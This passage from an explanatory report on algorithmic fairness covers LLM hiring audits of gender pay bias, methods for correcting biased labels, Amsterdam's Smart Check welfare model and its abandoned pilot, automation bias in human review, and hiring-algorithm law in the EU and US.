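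Every version of a CV had the same work history, education and skills, but the male and female versions had different names, titles, pronouns and descriptions. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", and the leadership phrases differed too. An employer could see some of those phrases as relevant to pay, so Keita and colleagues took 300 CVs and combined male names with the female descriptions, and female names with the male descriptions. Because they tested every combination, the total gap is the sum of the effect of the name and the effect of the description. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate for men when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

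| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit and men in the main salary test. The table resolves most of this contradiction by showing that the men's advantage came from the descriptions, which Gao and colleagues kept the same. The contradiction remains for DeepSeek. Version 3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points, but the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues used gave men higher salaries even when the descriptions were the same. If the two versions behave alike, an employer who used DeepSeek for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries than men.

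Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gender bias, but they used newer models than Keita and colleagues, changed only the names and didn't ask about pay. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. The simplest way to narrow this down would be to run the salary test on the newer models.

### What name audits can't show

Changing the name on a CV tests only one of the cues from which a model can infer an applicant's demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine models could infer it from the prose of CVs with identifying details removed. A model unaffected by names could still respond to dialect, a club or a gap in employment. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A name audit would have missed this fault, because the CVs in a matched pair differ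 only in the name, so either both or neither would have contained the word.

A model can also treat strong and weak candidates unequally across groups even when the average gap is zero. Suppose it scores strong candidates 8 and weak ones 4 in one group, but 7 and 5 in another. Both groups average 6, yet an employer who interviews only candidates with an 8 will see nobody from the second group. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored invented freelancers for software projects in France. Names made little difference on average, but the model weighted signals such as skills and experience differently for different groups. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study may have done something similar when they gave Black applicants less credit for a better CV.

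Hoffmann and colleagues, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, propose showing the same profiles and projects to human recruiters, which would be a much fairer comparison than any of those above. Gao and colleagues used Kline and colleagues' method, but their models and the 108 companies judged different applications for different postings.

None of the audits of language models tested a commercial hiring system such as Workday's, so they can't show whether that software discriminates. A hiring product's results also depend on the prompt, the cut-off and the order of the list, which the vendor chooses, and on the recruiter, who may then decide whom to interview.

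Name audits also don't measure whether a model chooses good candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, which would save a recruiter little work even if it had treated every name alike. Records of later job performance would be a better test of its choices, though they would cover only the people who were hired (the selective labels problem).

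## Correcting biased data and checking systems in use

When an audit finds a gap between groups, the right repair depends on whether label bias or historical bias caused it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the data. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on applying fairness methods to working products, notes that common fairness measures assume the labels are correct, and that researchers rarely check whether they are.

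### Better labels and random checks

The most direct way to fix a bad label is to replace it with a better one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used chronic conditions instead of medical costs. The developer needs evidence that the new label is less distorted than the old one. Obermeyer and colleagues could check against laboratory results, but many developers have nothing similar.

If outcomes are missing for cases an organisation normally leaves alone, it can check a random sample of them. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 benefit applications, and investigators find serious errors in 40 of the flagged ones. They also check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged applications and find serious errors in 3. Because they checked one in ten, this suggests that about 30 unflagged applications contain serious errors, so the model found 40 of roughly 70. Without the random sample, they would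 know only that 40% of the flagged applications had serious errors.

The estimate is rough. With only 3 errors found, the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 85. Comparing two groups would take a much larger sample. Random checks also subject people to investigation without any suspicion. A bank can approve a few loans it would usually refuse and accept the losses, but a court can't release people at random if it thinks they are dangerous. And if the investigators are harsher on one group, a random sample will contain the same bias.

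### Learning from experts who agree

Past decisions by experts can contain information that the recorded outcomes lack. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports need a home visit. Models used there predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. But a child can be at risk, and a visit can help, even if the child is never removed.

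Their method uses the workers' decisions to fill this gap:

1. Train a model to predict what the call workers decide.
2. Find the cases where it is confident, and where that confidence rests on the decisions of many workers instead of one or two.
3. Use the workers' decision as the label in those cases, and the recorded outcome in all the others.

The calculation in step 2 is needed because only one worker handled each call, so nobody can count how many would have agreed. In tests, the method made flags more reliable for risky cases that removal from the home doesn't capture. It can also supply labels where experts always make the same choice, so the other outcome never appears in the records.

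The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may instead share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that it's impossible to tell which from the data. At St George's, for example, the method could have found that staff consistently marked down applicants with non-European names, and treated this as expertise. If the school had also recorded students' exam results, the method would have replaced those results with the staff's judgements in the cases where their shared prejudice was strongest. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions favour one group. A large difference is a reason for caution but doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in need.

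### Reweighting and modelling the error

Developers who can't get better labels sometimes change how much each training example counts. A common version gives every example from group *a* with label *y* the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one, and investigators judged 40 of the first 100 and 60 of the second 100 worth investigating. Each Western applicant judged worth investigating gets a weight of 0.25/0.20, or 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. The weights are reversed for applicants judged not worth investigating. After weighting, the share worth investigating is 50% in both groups. This helps to correct the original difference if the investigators' bias created it, but introduces an error if the difference was real. The calculation is the same in either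 case.

The method in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also leaves the labels unchanged and reweights the examples. The paper explicitly states the assumption this requires, which is that correct labels exist and that whoever recorded the data may have been biased but was otherwise trying to be accurate. That could describe a loan officer judging applicants, but it fits arrest records less well, because police don't make arrests to label everyone who commits a crime.

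Another approach is to describe how the labels went wrong and build that into the training. In Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, the description for each group consists of two numbers: the share *n* of true positives that the records show as negative, and the share *m* of true negatives that they show as positive. If the model gives a person a probability *h* of being a true positive, the chance of a positive label in the records is

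$$P(\text{recorded positive}) = h(1-n) + (1-h)m$$

The developer trains the model so that this quantity matches the biased records, then uses *h* alone to make decisions. If half of a group would repay a loan and staff wrongly recorded 10% of those people as bad risks, the records would show 45% as good risks. The records would also show 45% if 90% would repay and staff had misrecorded half of them. The developer therefore has to get *n* and *m* from knowledge of the process or from a small set of cases with both labels. Adriaensen and colleagues don't try to learn them along with the model from the biased records, because many answers would fit equally well.

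*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proposes corrections for error rates that differ between groups, but warns that applying such remedies blindly may do more harm than good. For their tests, the researchers added errors to the data themselves because they lacked suitable data with real ones.

### Group thresholds and a simulated bank

A lender can also leave the data and the model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group, so that the groups are equal on some measure. The lender must then know each applicant's group and, if the measure is an error rate, have correct outcome data.

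*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a simulation, made with researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, of what happens when the recorded outcomes are wrong. In one version, men and women are equally creditworthy, but bank clerks are more lenient about men's deadlines, so men's repayment records look better. The researchers used these records both to train a model and to apply the remedies, then scored the results against true creditworthiness, which a real bank could never observe.

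As the clerks' bias grew, accuracy fell and most of the remedies failed. Cut-offs meant to equalise true positive rates, false positive rates or the reliability of approvals equalised them only in the biased records. For example, suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay, but the records count all 60 of those men and only 45 of those women as good risks. The bank approves 48 men and 36 women, all recorded as good risks. The recorded true positive rate is 80% for both groups, but the real rate is 80% for men and 60% for women.

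Removing gender from the model did work in the simulation, as did setting cut-offs that approved equal shares of men and women. The researchers' other versions of the simulation show that neither remedy works in every case. Two of those versions concern college admissions, where the model's input is test scores.

| Fault in the simulated data | Remove group from the model | Select equal shares of each group |
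|---|---|---|
| Records understate one group's repayment | Removes the bias | Removes the bias |
| One group really repays less often | Equalises approval rates | Equalises approval rates, less accurate |
| Test scores understate one group's ability | Creates bias, less accurate | Keeps the groups equal |
| One group's ability really is lower, through unequal opportunity | No effect | Equalises admissions, less accurate, other gaps widen |

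Removing the group backfires in the third row because the model needs it to correct the scores. If a group's scores are 50 points too low, a model that is given the group can learn to add 50 points. Removing the group has no effect in the fourth row because the scores already reflect the difference.

The success of equal approval rates in the first row also depends on the simulated bias being simple. The clerks' leniency changed every woman's underlying score by the same amount, and no other facts about applicants depended on gender. Baumann acknowledges that cut-offs would work less well against a less regular bias. The simulation is strong evidence that a remedy can appear to succeed while failing, but it is much weaker evidence that a real bank should simply delete gender from its data.

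Some fairness targets also produce strange decision rules. Baumann describes cases in which the most profitable way to make approvals equally reliable across groups is to approve the lowest-scoring people in one group and refuse the highest-scoring. An auditor who checked only the reliability of approvals would not detect this.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a real system and, unusually, also measured its own staff. Caseworkers there read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more applications with serious errors, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model, and the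 city ran the newsroom's tests on its own confidential data.

Amsterdam's welfare model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city admitted that its labels were partly subjective.

The city judged fairness by the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city could calculate this share by investigating only the people the model flagged, which makes it more practical than the false positive rate. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

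| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but its flags for them were more often correct. The figures imply that the people who labelled the data marked about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others as worth investigating. The figures can't show how much of that difference came from the applicants and how much from the labellers.

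The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, using new investigations that had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, much as in the example above. The shares of applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not looked at, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data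 by nationality would not protect narrower groups, such as migrant women.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts also disagree on when the pilot began (June according to Lighthouse Reports, April according to the city). If the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports says, neither side could properly compare the two methods.

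The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applications. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. If half of the training cases and only 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, the odds for an application with that score would be

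$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

which is a probability of about 9%. A higher cut-off could have fixed this, but it would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large bias but could not rule out a moderate one.

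In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group that included benefit recipients, had already asked the city to stop. It argued that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

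Caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected, then went back to screening applicants. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. It was reasonable to stop a model that led to more investigations for little benefit. It is harder to defend requiring proof that the model was fair while leaving a known bias in caseworkers' screening.

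Smart Check had looked good in tests on past applications, but it still needed to be checked in use. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. A city using such a system would therefore need to keep measuring how often it wrongly flags people in each group, and keep checking a random sample of unflagged applications.

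### Human review as a safeguard

Smart Check never rejected anyone by itself. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also planned training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. These steps could stop an application from being refused because of a wrong flag. They were less suited to catching errors the model missed, because an unflagged application reached investigators only if the employee handling it chose to refer it.

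Human review works only if people can tell when the system is wrong. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse choices when they overrode a score, and the doctors in the health programme corrected little of its bias. Experiments with deliberately biased advice also had discouraging results.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of each race at about equal rates when they had no advice or the advice favoured no race. When the system favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. The recommendations affected even some participants who thought them poor. The CVs were of similar quality, so participants lost little by following the advice, and they were not filling real jobs. Recruiters might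 resist more when one candidate is obviously better, but many real shortlists contain candidates who are hard to rank.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to classify images of tissue for an invented disease. Some received advice that was consistently wrong about one kind of image. They made that mistake more often than people who worked alone, and kept making it after the advice stopped. If the same happens at work, switching off a biased system won't immediately restore staff's earlier judgement, and an employer couldn't safely use those staff as an independent human baseline or a source of new labels.

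Hiding group membership from a system can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) considers a decision-maker who knows each person's group and overestimates the difference between groups. For example, a manager might believe that men score 10 points higher than women on a test, when the real gap is 2 points. An algorithm that ignores gender gives the manager one average for everybody. That average can correct the manager's estimate of the overall level, but it contains no evidence about the gap, so the manager still rates men 10 points higher.

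Separate averages for men and women do provide that evidence. If *δ* is the gap the manager believes in and *Δ* is the real one, the manager's new gap is on average

$$\frac{\sigma^2\delta + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2\Delta}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in the algorithm's data, *σ*² measures how much individuals vary, and *τ*² measures how unsure the manager was at the start. If the data get three times as much weight as the manager's earlier belief, the new gap is (10 + 3 × 2)/4, or 4 points.

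| Gap in the final ratings | Algorithm decides alone | Manager decides with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm ignores gender | 0 | 10 |
| Algorithm uses gender | 2 | 4 |

The researchers tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. Women had done better on average. Participants whose averages were not separated by gender predicted that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages for men and women predicted a gap indistinguishable from zero.

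These results are preliminary, and the cause differed slightly from the one in the theory. Participants who saw averages that ignored gender rated men and women about equally when they had the same age and education, but misjudged how age and education related to each gender's scores. The finding is still a good reason to test the person and the system together. It doesn't justify giving every system people's gender, because accurate averages can correct a mistaken belief but won't stop a manager who simply prefers men.

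### What the law asks for

British law on automated vehicles uses a careful human driver as its standard, but the main laws on biased data and decisions contain no such comparison.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used in high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Providers must state what their data are supposed to measure, examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The data must be relevant, representative enough for their purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer who used cost to stand for illness would have to state that assumption, so an auditor could at least challenge it. Amsterdam measured how biased its current staff were, but Article 10 doesn't require this. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can remain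 aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require a test of whether they correct the system's mistakes.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring software. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that other high-risk systems have until August 2028 and that the data duties themselves have not changed. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment mostly just gives more time.

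New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is more specific. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have had the tool independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, as in this invented example.

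| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 150 | 36 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

The combinations matter here because the ratio for Black women is much lower than the 0.89 for all women compared with all men. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US agencies have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

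Such a ratio can miss real discrimination. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the 108 large companies had a ratio of 0.92 for Black names (23.0% against 25.1%), above 0.8, although the names alone caused the gap. A low ratio can also suggest discrimination where there is none, if the groups' qualifications differ. And because the law doesn't require figures on recruiters, an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.67 need not find out whether its staff's ratio had been 0.60 or 0.90.

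Few employers seem to publish these audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

In the United States, a disparate-impact claim under Title VII doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. The applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that discriminates less. Human screening could be such an alternative, so a comparison with people may be relevant, but the statute doesn't require one.

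The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases since the executive order of April 2025. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Applicants themselves can still sue employers.

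Mobley v. Workday is the most prominent such suit. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss newer claims (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. A claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

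Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. A name audit would miss these signs. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications. The June ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.
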